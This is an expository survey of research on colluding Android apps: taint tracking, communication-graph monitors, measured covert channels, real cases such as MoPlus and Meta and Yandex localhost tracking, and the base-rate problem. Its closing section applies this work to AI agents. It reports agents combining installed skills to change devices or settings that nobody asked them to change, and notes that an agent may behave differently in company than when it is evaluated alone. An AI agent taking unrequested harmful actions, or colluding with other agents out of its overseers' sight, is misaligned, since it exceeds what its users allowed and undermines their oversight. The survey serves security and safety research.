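5. The weather app sends one of these values to the internet. TaintDroid logs the label, the app and the destination.

Each file, like each message, has a single set of labels. This saves time and memory but labels too much data. If the contacts app sends a phone number and a greeting together, the greeting is also labelled "contacts". The worst case was the IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber. It begins with codes for the country and the network, which Android uses in so many messages that the label spread to unrelated data. Enck and colleagues had to stop labelling the IMSI for their study of real apps. They also built a version that labels individual bytes of a message, but it slowed messaging by 50% to 475%, compared with 35% to 230% for whole-message labels.

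TaintDroid applies its rules in the interpreter, the part of Android that executes most app code. Native code runs directly on the processor instead, so these rules don't cover it. For Android's own native functions, TaintDroid uses summaries of how data moves through them or assumes that the result depends on every input. It does not let apps load their own native libraries. In 2010, fewer than 5% of popular free apps included such libraries.

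The phone stayed usable despite this monitoring. A benchmark of pure computation ran 32% slower, but setting up a phone call took only 26 milliseconds longer.

Enck and colleagues tested TaintDroid on 30 popular apps, chosen at random from 358 that could use the internet and at least one of the location, camera or microphone. Twenty handled private data suspiciously, and 15 of these sent the phone's location to advertising or analytics servers without asking. Some sent it in a binary format, which a simple search of the network traffic for coordinates would have missed. A manual check found no mistaken labels, though 37 of the reported transfers were clearly legitimate, such as a location sent to fetch a map. TaintDroid can detect that a location left the phone, but a person or a separate policy has to decide whether it should have. The study examined each app's behaviour separately, so it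 does not show how well TaintDroid detects collusion.

### Implicit flow

TaintDroid tracks data that a program copies or calculates with. A program can also pass on information through its choice of which instructions to run, which is an implicit flow. In the textbook example, `secret` is a labelled variable that is either 0 or 1:

```
1  copy = 0
2  if secret == 1: copy = 1
```

After these two lines, `copy` always equals `secret`. But the program has assigned only constants to `copy`, and constants have no label, so TaintDroid would not report `copy` leaving the phone.

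The monitor could also label any variable that the program changes inside a branch that depends on the secret, but this catches the leak only when `secret` is 1. When `secret` is 0, the program skips the assignment in line 2, so `copy` gets no label, although its value of 0 still reveals the secret. A monitor that follows only the executed instructions has no record of what the other branch would have changed.

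Tracking implicit flows, in which data leaks through the choice of branch a program takes, requires static analysis to label everything that either branch might affect. Enck and colleagues warn that the labels would spread so widely that false alerts would be rampant. They accept that a truly malicious app can use implicit flows to escape TaintDroid, but argue that deliberate use of them is itself a sign of malicious intent, which static analysis might detect. So TaintDroid is much better suited to careless or intrusive apps than to apps whose developers are trying to evade it, as colluding developers may well do.

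### XManDroid: a live graph of communication

*XManDroid* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem by recording which apps have communicated instead of tracking data. It blocks a new link between apps if that link would bring together permissions that a policy keeps apart.

With *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) again standing for the permissions of two apps, let *Z* be a dangerous combination, such as location and internet access. The 2012 paper defines the danger of collusion by three conditions:

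- neither app has the whole combination: *Z* ⊄ *P*(*A*) and *Z* ⊄ *P*(*B*);
- together they have it: *Z* ⊆ *P*(*A*) ∪ *P*(*B*); and
- a communication path connects them.

XManDroid applies its test only when apps try to communicate, whereas the Prolog filter applied a similar test to apps that could, and this makes a large difference. Bugiel and colleagues calculated that if Kirin, which checks permissions at installation, enforced their policy, each of their 50 test apps would conflict with 27 others on average.

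XManDroid stores the state of the phone as a graph. Each node is an app, or a group of apps from the same developer that share a sandbox, and each edge is a link that has occurred between two nodes. Almost every app contacts Android's own services, so if Android were a single node, nearly all apps would be connected through it and the policy would block far too much. Bugiel and colleagues therefore gave each system service and each system content provider its own node.

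Apps can also leave messages for each other inside these services, for example in the contacts database. XManDroid records which apps wrote each row. When another app reads the database, XManDroid removes any row written by an app that the policy bars from communicating with the reader. It does not refuse the whole request, because an app could interpret the refusal as a signal. If the blocked data is a phone setting, XManDroid returns an empty value, which Bugiel and colleagues acknowledge still leaks one bit.

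### One blocked call

The 2011 report gives an example with two apps. App A can use the internet but not the location. App B can use the location but not the internet. App B has already contacted the location service, so the graph has an edge between app B and that service. The policy forbids a chain that links an app like A, an app like B and the location service.

1. A tries to contact B. Android's normal permission check finds nothing wrong and approves the call.
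2. XManDroid looks for an earlier decision about this pair and finds none.
3. It compares the two apps with the rule. A matches the description of the internet app and B matches that of the location app, which leaves only the location service to find.
4. It searches the nodes connected to A. None is the location service.
5. It searches the nodes connected to B and finds the location service. An edge between A and B would complete the forbidden chain.
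6. It blocks the call and stores the decision, so that it can answer the next attempt without another search.

The apps could not have avoided detection by changing the order. If A and B had communicated before B asked for the location, the edge between B and the location service would have completed the same chain. A called B, so the location would have to travel against the direction of the call, but this makes no difference because a call can return data and XManDroid treats the link as running in both directions. XManDroid never checks whether B was going to send the location.

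### Files, sockets and wrongly denied communication

The 2011 version covered only communication through Android's middleware, the layer between the apps and the kernel. Apps can bypass that layer by sharing a file or opening a socket, a direct connection between running programs. In 2012, Bugiel and colleagues added controls inside the kernel, using a security module called TOMOYO Linux. The kernel can identify which app is opening a file but not that app's Android permissions, so TOMOYO passes the request to the middleware, which checks it against the graph and returns a decision. Only files that other apps can read or write become nodes in the graph.

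Twenty students tested the 2011 version of XManDroid with 50 popular apps. It made 3,824 checks and blocked 98 communications (2.6%). All 98 were false alarms, and the students noticed the disruption. The system settings caused 45 of them, the power service caused 17, and one custom launcher, an app that replaces the home screen and starts other apps, caused 29. This prototype did not yet filter the data in system services.

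Bugiel and colleagues added the filtering and a rule that lets one app start another with an intent that contains no extra data before their 2012 test with 25 users and 50 apps. They did not observe the system wrongly denying any communication. The system also caught every attack in their test suite, including Soundcomber's use of covert channels in Android's services.

The researchers were surprised to see no false alarms, because the policy was broad and the graph may assume more data flow than occurs. Their explanation is that the apps rarely communicated directly. None of the 50 apps shared data through files or Unix sockets, and direct messages mostly served to start another app or to share something at the user's request. The result might not hold on a phone whose apps exchange more data. The perfect detection score also comes from the researchers' own test apps, which copied published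 attacks that the system had rules against. The exception for starting apps leaves a gap too, because the researchers note that an intent without data can still serve as a covert signal.

A new decision took about 6 milliseconds and a stored one took 0.4, both too short for a user to notice. A mistaken refusal is more disruptive, because developers rarely write code to handle refusals, so the app may crash.

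### Ten covert channels on two phones

In a 2012 study, Marforio and colleagues independently tested TaintDroid and XManDroid on a Nexus One. They built six overt and ten covert channels and measured each one ten times on that phone and ten times on a Samsung Galaxy S without the tools. The table groups the covert channels by the resource that carries the signal.

| Covert channel | Nexus One (bits per second) | Galaxy S (bits per second) | TaintDroid | XManDroid |
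|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a message, not its contents | 3,351 | 4,324 | missed | caught |
| State of a socket | 2,611 | 1,648 | missed | caught |
| Phone settings (three channels) | 47–240 | 66–285 | missed | caught |
| System statistics (two channels) | 8–158 | 3–139 | missed | caught |
| Free storage space | 13 | 10 | missed | missed |
| Processor speed and timing (two channels) | 3.7–4.9 | 0.47–3.7 | missed | missed |

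Marforio and colleagues do not list the settings channels among those XManDroid missed, though they do not discuss its result for these channels separately. Bugiel and colleagues had caught Soundcomber's use of settings in their own tests.

TaintDroid missed all ten covert channels because no labelled value passes through them. The receiving app infers each bit from the state of the phone and records it as a new, unlabelled value. Among the overt channels, TaintDroid reported data sent through internal storage and broadcast intents but missed data sent through shared preferences, the system log and external storage (the memory card). The log's native code lost the labels, and the memory card's file system could not store them. Enck and colleagues later added support for memory cards in a format that can store labels.

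TaintDroid detects a leak only if the data still has its label, even on the overt channels it covers. Marforio and colleagues tested four ways of removing labels inside the first app, all based on implicit flow or covert signalling. The fastest processed about 27 million bits a second. Once the label was gone, the app could send the data through any fast overt channel without triggering an alert.

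XManDroid did better because removing a label does not affect it. Marforio and colleagues report that it could stop every overt channel except the system log, although they inferred some of these results from its design. Among the covert channels, it missed only free storage and the two that depend on the processor. On the Nexus One, this lowered the top covert-channel speed available to an attacker from 3,351 bits a second to 13.

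### Why a few bits per second are enough

A location consists of two numbers, latitude and longitude. At 32 bits each, they come to 64 bits. A channel that transmits 3.7 bits a second can send them in

64 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 17 seconds.

Marforio and colleagues give a slightly longer time, 19.4 seconds. The slowest channel, at 0.47 bits a second, would need about 136 seconds, plus 79 seconds for the two apps to synchronise, so the whole transfer would take less than four minutes. The phone's owner may leave it unattended all night. Soundcomber's 16 bytes, enough for a credit card number, would take 35 seconds at 3.7 bits a second.

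Slow channels do limit the theft of larger files. Even at 13 bits a second, a one-megabyte photograph would take about a week to send. XManDroid therefore offers real protection for photographs and recordings, but almost none for a location, a password or a short command.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists knew of this problem long before smartphones. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants to prevent the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

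The program might write the data to a file or send a message. It could also encode information in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the changes in speed. Later researchers have also used "covert channel" for the misuse of storage such as phone settings. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than what happens.

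Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical because the confined program could not call any other program, including the operating system. If the program may call others, each of them must be either trustworthy or confined too. A trustworthy operating system must block every channel it provides, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

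Random noise does not solve the problem either. Lampson observed that if a program has any effect on the computer's performance, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. The system could instead make the program's visible behaviour match a pattern that the customer specifies, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Because this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can transmit when the customer can accept some leakage. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but covert channels only with an "unreasonable performance penalty".

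The remedies that Marforio and colleagues propose for phones have similar drawbacks, and each targets a channel that researchers have already discovered. Their timing channel depends on differences of about 6 milliseconds, so Android could disrupt it by giving most apps a clock accurate only to within five seconds. Games and other apps that need exact timing would then have to request a new permission. To close the channel that uses free storage space, Android could give each app a quota and show it only the space left in that quota.

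### Blocking harmless sharing, and waiting for the next channel

Marforio and colleagues criticise XManDroid because it doesn't check what the apps are sending, and so blocks harmless data along with stolen data. They also criticise it as reactive, because its developers have to add a hook, a piece of monitoring code, to each part of Android that apps might use as a channel, and can do so only once they know about the channel.

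If two apps had a dangerous combination of permissions, TaintDroid would let them exchange a recipe, because a recipe has no label, but XManDroid would block the exchange. If one of the apps stripped the label from a stolen address book, TaintDroid would let that through too, while XManDroid would still block the link. If XManDroid also used labels to decide what to block, it would raise fewer false alarms, but apps could evade it by removing the labels.

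Marforio and colleagues also suggest a test that would work without first identifying the channel. An analyst would run each app alone on an emulator (a simulated phone), then run the apps in pairs and compare the records of their behavior. Colluding apps would probably behave differently together because they would detect each other and begin to communicate, and the analyst might see that difference without seeing the signal itself.

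They did not build this test, and they concede that it would not scale to every pair of apps. They propose starting with popular apps or apps that people tend to install together. The test would also need to recognise innocent changes in behaviour, since a picture app may well behave differently when an email app is available. It would miss colluding apps that stay inactive during the test, for example because they wait for a phone call.

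### Combining static and dynamic analysis

*SIAT* describes a tool that addresses XManDroid's false alarms by also checking what the receiving app does with the data. The tool's Monitor extends TaintDroid with more than 80 labels and records which app sent each intent, which app received it and whether labelled data reached a sensitive function. Its Analyzer extracts the apps' components and permissions from their files and combines them with the Monitor's logs. It reports collusion when the sender lacks the permission for what the receiver does with the data, and the receiver lacks the permission to obtain that data itself.

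Running thousands of apps by hand would take too long, so SIAT's developers first used static analysis to select apps that could communicate. They then wrote a script for each selected app to trigger its functions while the Monitor was running. The Monitor therefore never checks apps that the static analysis wrongly excludes.

In a comparison on 46 malicious paths between apps, SIAT found 45 and raised no false alarms. XManDroid found 37 with 10 false alarms, and the static tool DIALDroid found 25 with 14. But SIAT's developers had written the apps for 26 of the paths. On the other 20, SIAT found 19, XManDroid 18 and DIALDroid 15. SIAT's main advantage there was that it raised no false alarms, while XManDroid raised 8 and DIALDroid 12.

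All eight of XManDroid's false alarms came from a sample of 75 real apps, which supports Marforio and colleagues' criticism that it blocks harmless sharing. Bugiel and colleagues reported no false alarms, partly because they used a narrower definition. They looked for communication that the system wrongly denied while people were using the apps, whereas SIAT's developers also counted cases in which the receiver obtained sensitive data but did nothing harmful with it. For example, SIAT's developers describe a false alarm in earlier tools in which a photo album passed the phone's location to a camera app, which never stored it or sent it on.

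The comparison did not test covert channels. SIAT examines intents and relies on TaintDroid's labels, so an app that strips the labels or avoids intents should escape it. TaintDroid also ties SIAT to Android 4.3, because later versions of Android execute apps differently.

Other researchers have developed policy enforcement and taint tracking separately. According to *SIAT*, FlaskDroid enforces access rules in both the middleware and the kernel, and SCLib controls communication between apps without modifying Android. SEALANT uses static analysis to find risky links, then enforces a policy on them while the apps run. TaintART and TaintMan bring taint tracking to Android's newer runtime, and *SIAT* suggests building on them to replace TaintDroid.

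## What was found on real phones, and can collusion be told from cooperation?

Bosu and colleagues ran DIALDroid on 110,150 real apps. Of these, 100,206 were among the most downloaded apps on Google Play in June 2015, and 9,944 were malicious apps from a collection called VirusShare. Earlier studies had covered a few hundred apps at most. The researchers looked for two problems in each pair. In a leak, the receiving app takes sensitive data from an intent and writes it to a file or log, or sends it off the phone. In a privilege gain, the receiving app obtains data that it has no permission to read for itself. These are the results for the Google Play apps:

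| Problem | Sender apps | Receiver apps | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak and privilege gain | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
| Privilege gain only | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |
| Leak only | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |

All of these pairs communicated by implicit intent. Bosu and colleagues found no leak or privilege gain through explicit intents, which name the receiver.

### Many pairs, few senders

The 33 senders in the first row average about 500 partners each, which makes deliberate collusion hard to believe. One sender is an app that gives Muslim prayer times. It puts the phone's location into Android's general-purpose intent for sending text, and Bosu and colleagues found 1,540 other apps that could accept it. For 32 of those apps, the result was both a leak and a privilege gain. An acupuncture app, for example, would write the location to a file. On a real phone, Android usually asks the user to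 pick an app to handle such an intent, so the developer probably just wanted to let people share their location. The survey also counts pairs in a collection, and does not show that anyone had both apps on the same phone.

Bosu and colleagues conclude that research on collusion should concentrate on implicit intents. But the lack of explicit ones also suggests that few of these pairs were deliberate. A developer with an accomplice knows which app to address, whereas an implicit intent may bring up a menu or reach a stranger. (A careful attacker might still choose an implicit intent with an unusual action, to keep the partner's name out of the code.)

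Most of the leaks were also less serious than they sound. In the whole collection, including the malware, 49.0% of the leaks ended in shared preferences and 48.3% in the system log. A preferences file is private unless the developer makes it public, and newer versions of Android show an app only its own log entries. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data that went to the internet or into a text message, only 325 of the 16,712 pairs remained, with 16 senders and 32 receivers.

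Even some of the remaining cases look harmless. In Bosu and colleagues' first example of the most serious category, an app for paraglider and light-aircraft pilots reads the pilot's location and opens a texting app with the location in the message. The texting app, which has no permission to read the location, then sends it. This fits the definitions of a leak and a privilege gain, but a pilot would also text their position to a friend this way.

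In their second example, an app for searching Craigslist passes the SIM card's serial number to a location-recording app called DroidToCAD, which writes it to a log. The researchers later read DroidToCAD's code to check a different pair and found that it expected the incoming text to be a file path, so they counted that pair as a probable false alarm. Their second example may be a false alarm for the same reason.

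A privilege gain between two apps from the same developer would be better evidence of a plan. Bosu and colleagues found 200 of these, but 194 involved only the name of the country. The other six passed a precise location between three pairs of apps. In one pair, a price-comparison app put the location into an intent for opening an app, and a shopping app from the same company could receive it. Even this match could be an accident, because a great many apps accept that intent.

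Bosu and colleagues write that it was "extremely challenging" to infer the developers' intentions. DIALDroid traces only the path of the data, which can look the same in collusion, collaboration and carelessness. To tell the three apart, an analyst would need to know who wrote both apps, what the developers told the user, and whether anyone collects the data at the other end.

### MoPlus: collusion through a shared library

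Blasco and colleagues found a much clearer case when they ran their Prolog filter on the McAfee collection and it picked out a group of apps that communicated through both intents and shared preferences. The researchers read the code and found that all the apps contained MoPlus, a library from the Chinese company Baidu. Security researchers had known since November 2015 that the library was malicious, but not that its copies worked together. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* describes the case as, to the researchers' knowledge, "the first instance of collusion found in the wild".

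MoPlus can open a small web server on the phone. By sending commands to this server, an outsider can read the phone's location and its IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, or add contacts. On a "rooted" phone, where the owner has unlocked full control of the system, the server can also install apps silently.

A library has only the permissions of the app that contains it, so MoPlus could do more in some apps than in others. Its copies therefore chose the best host on each phone:

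1. When a copy starts, it checks that its host has a minimum set of permissions, including internet access, and that the host's developer has not disabled the service. If a check fails, the copy gives its host a priority of zero.
2. Otherwise it calculates a priority. This depends, among other things, on whether the host can read the contacts, whether it came with the phone's system software, and a value set in its manifest.
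3. It writes the priority to a preferences file that every other app can read.
4. It asks Android which installed apps respond to MoPlus's own intents, reads the priority in each app's file, and picks the highest.
5. It sends an intent that only the winning app can receive, and the copy of MoPlus in that app starts the server.

The hosts included Baidu's search app, a jewel game and a puzzle game. Suppose a phone has all three, and only the search app can read the contacts. If the apps are otherwise equal, all three copies will select the search app, and the outsider will get its permissions.

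This case differs from the usual example of the contacts app and the weather app. Every host that passed the first check could already reach the internet, and the winner carried out the harmful actions alone. The other apps only published a priority and helped to start the server. They would not count as colluding under the 2016 definition, which requires every colluding app to perform part of the threat. A taint tracker that labels contacts and locations would have found nothing in the preferences files, because a priority is not private data. The Prolog filter caught the group because its rules check only what each app can access and whether the apps can communicate.

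The app developers did not need to cooperate, or even know about one another. Whoever wrote MoPlus wrote the code for both sending and receiving, and the developers spread it by building the library into their apps. Many other channels in the McAfee collection also came from libraries. Blasco and colleagues examined the ten most common channels that used shared preferences and traced most of them to five libraries. The most common intents came mostly from advertising libraries.

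This also affects how much work an investigator has to do. A later paper, *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration* (Asavoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2018), reports that the MoPlus library was in more than 5,000 Android installation files. Those files form about 12.5 million pairs, but an analyst who has read the library's code once can search each file for it instead of examining the pairs.

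### Starting from data in the wrong hands

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) started with apps that had data they should not have and then looked for the channel, whereas the Prolog filter starts with apps that could communicate. They ran 88,113 popular apps from Google Play on about a dozen phones with a modified version of Android, while a program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. They knew each phone's identifiers and location, so they could search the apps' internet traffic for those values, including in encoded form. They treated an app as suspect if it sent out a value it had no permission to read.

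They then grouped the suspect transmissions by type of data and destination, and read the code of one app from each group to find out how it had obtained the data. Finally, they searched all the apps for a distinctive piece of text from that code, such as a file name or an encryption key. The method needs no list of possible channels, because it starts from the data the apps sent.

Two libraries passed the phone's IMEI between apps through a hidden file on the memory card. One library came from Baidu and the other from Salmonads, a company that provides analytics and advertising services to Chinese app developers. If the host app was allowed to read the IMEI, the library saved the number in the file, and copies of the library in apps without that permission read it from there. Reardon and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the files' contents with their own values, which the libraries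 then sent to their companies' servers. The researchers call the file a covert channel, although external storage is meant for sharing data and only the file was hidden.

They observed 13 apps sending an IMEI obtained in this way, including Disney's app for its Hong Kong park, and found the code in 159 apps. Baidu's code was in 153 of them, of which 133 had permission to read the IMEI and could have written the file. The other 20, with at least 700 million installations combined, could get the IMEI only from the file. As with MoPlus, the same company had written both the code that stored the data and the code that read it.

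Reardon and colleagues tested each app by itself and uninstalled it afterwards, but they still caught apps sharing data, evidently because a file from an earlier test had stayed on the memory card. Their set-up would have missed two apps that had to run at the same time, for example to signal through the processor's speed. It would also have missed MoPlus's choice of host, because no app needs a permission to know another app's priority.

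An app can obtain data it has no permission to read without breaking the rules. Seventy apps sent out the phone's location without permission to read it, but most had received it from advertising servers, which seem to have estimated it from the phone's internet address. The researchers found only one app that had taken the location from the phone itself, the photo app Shutterfly, which read the coordinates stored in the user's pictures.

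Shutterfly used a side channel, in which a single app gets protected data by an unguarded route. Reardon and colleagues accept that its developers may not have intended to learn anyone's location. They are more critical of OpenX, an advertising company whose library tried to read the Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal where a phone is. The library first requested the address in the approved way, and read it from an unprotected system file only if Android denied the request. Reardon and colleagues write that such cases "do not easily admit an innocent explanation", and that code which reads data legitimately and then stores it for other apps is even harder to excuse. A fallback like OpenX's is better evidence of intent than a data path alone, because the programmer has prepared for a refusal, but an analyst can find it only by reading the code around the path.

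### Meta, Yandex and the phone's local ports

A more recent case involved apps and web pages. Meta and the Russian internet company Yandex provide scripts that website owners add to their pages to measure visits and advertising. A phone's browser is supposed to isolate these scripts from the phone's apps, but Vlummens, Girish and colleagues found in *Bridges to Self* (2026) that the scripts were secretly communicating with the companies' own Android apps through localhost, an address a device uses to connect to itself. The apps listened on certain ports, numbered connection points at that address, and the scripts connected to them. Neither Android nor the browser asked the user for permission.

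Meta's script gave the Facebook or Instagram app a cookie that identified the browser, and the app sent it to Meta. Because people are normally logged in to those apps, Meta could link their web browsing to their accounts, even if they browsed in private mode or had deleted their cookies. In Yandex's version, the app gave the script the phone's advertising ID and other identifiers, which the script sent to Yandex. In both versions, the script and the app could each reach the internet. They combined information from the script about which pages the person visited with information from the app about whose phone it was.

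In this case, Vlummens and colleagues started from the channel rather than testing all 500 million combinations of 100,000 websites and 5,000 apps. They loaded each website in an automated browser that posed as an Android phone, and recorded any attempt to connect to localhost. They also ran the apps on modified phones and noted which ports the apps opened. They then loaded pages containing the suspect scripts on phones that had the apps, captured the traffic in both directions, and searched it for identifiers they already knew.

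From a US address in April 2025, the researchers found 17,368 websites that used WebRTC, a technology for video calls, to contact localhost. Meta's script did this on 99.2% of them. Another 1,379 websites used ordinary web requests, and Yandex accounted for 95.1% of those. Yandex had been doing this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. Both stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings.

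Checking whether apps had data they shouldn't have could in principle have exposed Meta, since its apps were sending out a browser cookie that they had no ordinary way of reading. But the Facebook and Instagram apps began listening only some tens of seconds after the user switched away from them, so the tester would have needed to visit a suitable web page while the app was in the background. Yandex's apps waited about three days before opening their ports, so a ten-minute test would have missed them. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, which co-led the work, suspected that Yandex had chosen this delay to evade investigation. The one public clue came in September 2024, when several web developers asked on Meta's forum why its script was contacting localhost, and nobody answered.

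A connection to localhost does not prove tracking. Some apps use one to complete a login begun in the browser, and some anti-fraud services check a visitor's ports for signs of remote control. Vlummens and colleagues had to examine the company, the port and the contents of the messages to tell these uses apart. Yandex's code also showed signs of concealment. Its script contacted a web address that looked like an ordinary remote site but pointed back to the phone. Its apps fetched their list of ports from a server, so that Yandex could change the ports without updating the apps.

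### Features that might separate collusion from collaboration

In all these cases, an expert had to read the code. In their 2018 paper, Asavoae and colleagues asked whether a machine-learning program could tell collusion from cooperation instead. They proposed several features a program might use, and tried the measurable ones on eight apps containing MoPlus. For comparison, they used Facebook with three of Amazon's apps, because Amazon's shopping app lets people share products on Facebook.

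| Feature | Amazon with Facebook | MoPlus apps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declared permissions that the pair uses | 0.10–0.18 | 0.17–0.29 |
| Permissions used but not declared | 0 | 0–2 |
| Code similarity | 0.26 | 0.008–1 |

Asavoae and colleagues see some promise in the first feature, since the MoPlus apps mostly have higher values. But the ranges overlap, and the difference is the opposite of what they expected. They reasoned that malicious developers would request many permissions to gain more privileges, which would tend to give a low share. Undeclared permissions don't separate the groups any better, because 21 of the 28 MoPlus pairs also had none.

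The researchers expected colluding apps to have similar code because the same team would have written them. But the only MoPlus pairs that scored higher than the Amazon and Facebook pair were copies or versions of the same app. The other 24 pairs scored lower, probably because the apps shared one library but little else. The measurement was also poor. It gave a similarity of only 0.07 between an app's original source code and a version reconstructed from its installation file.

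Two other features failed to separate the groups. One was the use of tools that obscure code, which legitimate developers also use to protect their work. The other was whether an app checks which other apps are on the phone. A colluding app needs this check to find its partner, but a shopping app also needs it to decide whether to offer a Facebook button.

Features concerning what the user knows seem most useful. Amazon says in its app's store description that users can share products on Facebook, while the MoPlus apps' descriptions did not mention their links with other apps. Asavoae and colleagues also wanted to measure whether an app shows the user what it is sharing, for example with a "Share" button, but they could not find a suitable tool. Undocumented sharing is only a reason to look further, since developers of harmless apps also leave things out of their descriptions.

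Asavoae and colleagues did not train a classifier because they had only one known group of colluding apps, and a classifier trained on it might learn to recognise only MoPlus. They suggest training on benign pairs alone and looking for pairs that differ from them. This would require no malicious examples, but someone would still have to establish that the benign pairs were benign.

### Judging the message instead of the permissions

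Elish and colleagues tried to measure the user's part in an exchange directly. They analysed 7,251 apps from Google Play and found 197 pairs that communicated by explicit intent. For each message, they checked four things:

- whether it depended on something the user did, such as pressing a button;
- whether it carried sensitive data;
- whether the receiving component was open to any app;
- whether the message could lead the receiver to perform a "critical operation", such as using the network or writing a file.

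Their rules give a warning only if there is a critical operation. The risk is then high if the user did not trigger the message and the receiving component is open to all, and medium if only one of these is true. Sensitive data is one of the four features but does not affect the result.

These rules flagged 39 of the 197 pairs, 32 as high risk and 7 as medium. XManDroid's permission rules flagged 152. One of those rules forbids an app that can read the phone's location from communicating with an app that can use the internet, and 149 pairs broke it. In 108 of the 152 pairs, the messages carried no sensitive data and led to no critical operation.

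Elish and colleagues treat the difference as a reduction in false alarms, but they did not know which pairs, if any, were colluding. A tool can also produce fewer warnings by missing more attacks. Virus scanners had judged every app in the study benign, so all 39 warnings may have been false. None of the flagged messages carried sensitive data, so at worst these pairs could have misused the phone's functions.

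The app with the most risky connections was Adobe AIR, a program that other apps need in order to run. Many apps contact it without any action by the user, and its components are open to all of them, so it matches the description of a high-risk receiver. Elish and colleagues also examined PdaNet, an app for sharing a phone's internet connection, which sends messages to an add-on called FoxFi without any action by the user. FoxFi reads and writes data in response. The researchers say confirming whether this is collusion would require further investigation. But parts of PdaNet's own code have FoxFi in their names, so the two probably come from the same developer, and an add-on needs to respond to its main app to be useful.

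### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good classifier would raise mostly false alarms if very few app pairs were colluding. The naive Bayes filter caught 95% of colluding pairs in its most favourable test and wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean ones. If an app store checked a million pairs and one in 10,000 was colluding, a filter with those rates would catch 95 of the 100 colluding pairs and wrongly flag about 58,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

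In general, let *p* be the base rate (the share of pairs that are colluding), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged pair is colluding is

*P*(colluding | flagged) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.057994) ≈ 0.0016.

Catching every colluding pair would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, because it would add only five true alarms to the 95. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.8% to about 0.01%, or one clean pair in 10,000, for half the alarms to be true.

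The base rate here is an assumption, and the real one may be much lower. Asavoae and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was "close to zero" as far as anyone knew. If one pair of apps in a million colluded, only about one alarm in 61,000 would be true.

Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged pairs would leave about 90 colluding pairs and 3,400 clean ones, raising the share of true alarms to one in 38. A third test would raise it to about one in three. But this works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Two tests that both rely on permissions would tend to flag the same clean pairs.

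Reardon and colleagues searched for apps that had obtained data without permission, and had far fewer false alarms. If each app counts once for each type of data, their paper describes 61 cases in which an app had bypassed the permission system and about 69 in which it had sent out a location for some other reason. Nearly half of these suspected cases were therefore real, although only 13 of the 61 involved data passed between apps. An app rarely has a good reason to hold a number that its user never allowed it to read, whereas many harmless apps exchange messages.

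## Which features of the app problem reappear among AI agents, and which do not?

The contacts app and the weather app have an obvious counterpart in a company that gives one agent its customer records and another an email account. To reuse the methods developed for phones, an analyst needs an equivalent among agents for each part of the phone setting. These are the closest matches for five of them:

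| On a phone | Among agents | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Tool grant | Harmless grants can add up to a harmful set | A grant does not fix what the agent can do with the tool |
| Intent | Message | An operator can log the sender, receiver and time | Messages have no declared type |
| Shared preferences | Shared memory or message board | One party leaves data where another finds it | Agents can settle on the place while running |
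| Common library | Common base model or installed skill | Both ends have the same origin | Nobody can search a model's weights for the relevant routine |
| App store review | Evaluation of a single agent | Both examine one component at a time | An agent may behave differently in company |

### Permissions and tool grants

Much of the evidence on combined grants concerns skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that a user installs to give an agent a new ability, such as reading expense files. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They sorted what the skills can do into eight capabilities and wrote ten rules, each forbidding a combination of capabilities. Individually, 651 skills broke no rule, but 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills (22%) broke at least one. The most common forbidden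 combination was reading files and sending data over the network, much like the theft of the contacts.

Wang and colleagues modelled this approach on Android tools, including COVERT, and like them, it raises many false alarms. With help from two language models, a person checked 200 of the flagged combinations. Weighted by how common each combination was, about 18% were real risks. Of the 20 checked that paired file reading with network access, only 2 were real risks.

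Some of the false alarms come from a difference between skills and apps. An Android app declares its permissions in a manifest, and the system enforces them. A skill's manifest is a description in ordinary language, so Wang and colleagues had to infer capabilities by searching the descriptions and scripts for phrases that suggested them. About 18% of the phrases they counted as evidence of access to credentials appeared near a negating word. On a sample of 50 skills, their labels agreed only slightly with a language model's.

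Skills in the same agent also need no channel between them, because the agent reads the output of one and can pass it to the other. The Prolog filter for apps could discard pairs that had no way to communicate, but that condition would not rule out any pair of skills in the same agent.

Whether a risky pair leads to harm depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models pairs of skills that together could download a program and run it, and asked the models directly to do so. In nine trials each, Haiku 4.5 always issued both commands, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. They also gave the same request to six models from other companies, which complied in 11 of 18 trials with a suspect pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills at all, so the pair was evidently not what made them comply.

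Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested whether agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for. In each of 150 cases, one skill could find something, such as a device or an access setting, and another could change it. The instructions described an ordinary task. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the item it had found with the first. This happened in 33.6% of trials on average across nine models, compared with at most 1.7% for any model with one skill alone. The single-skill rate is low largely by design, because a skill that only finds things cannot change them. The variation between models is more informative. With identical skills and tasks, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

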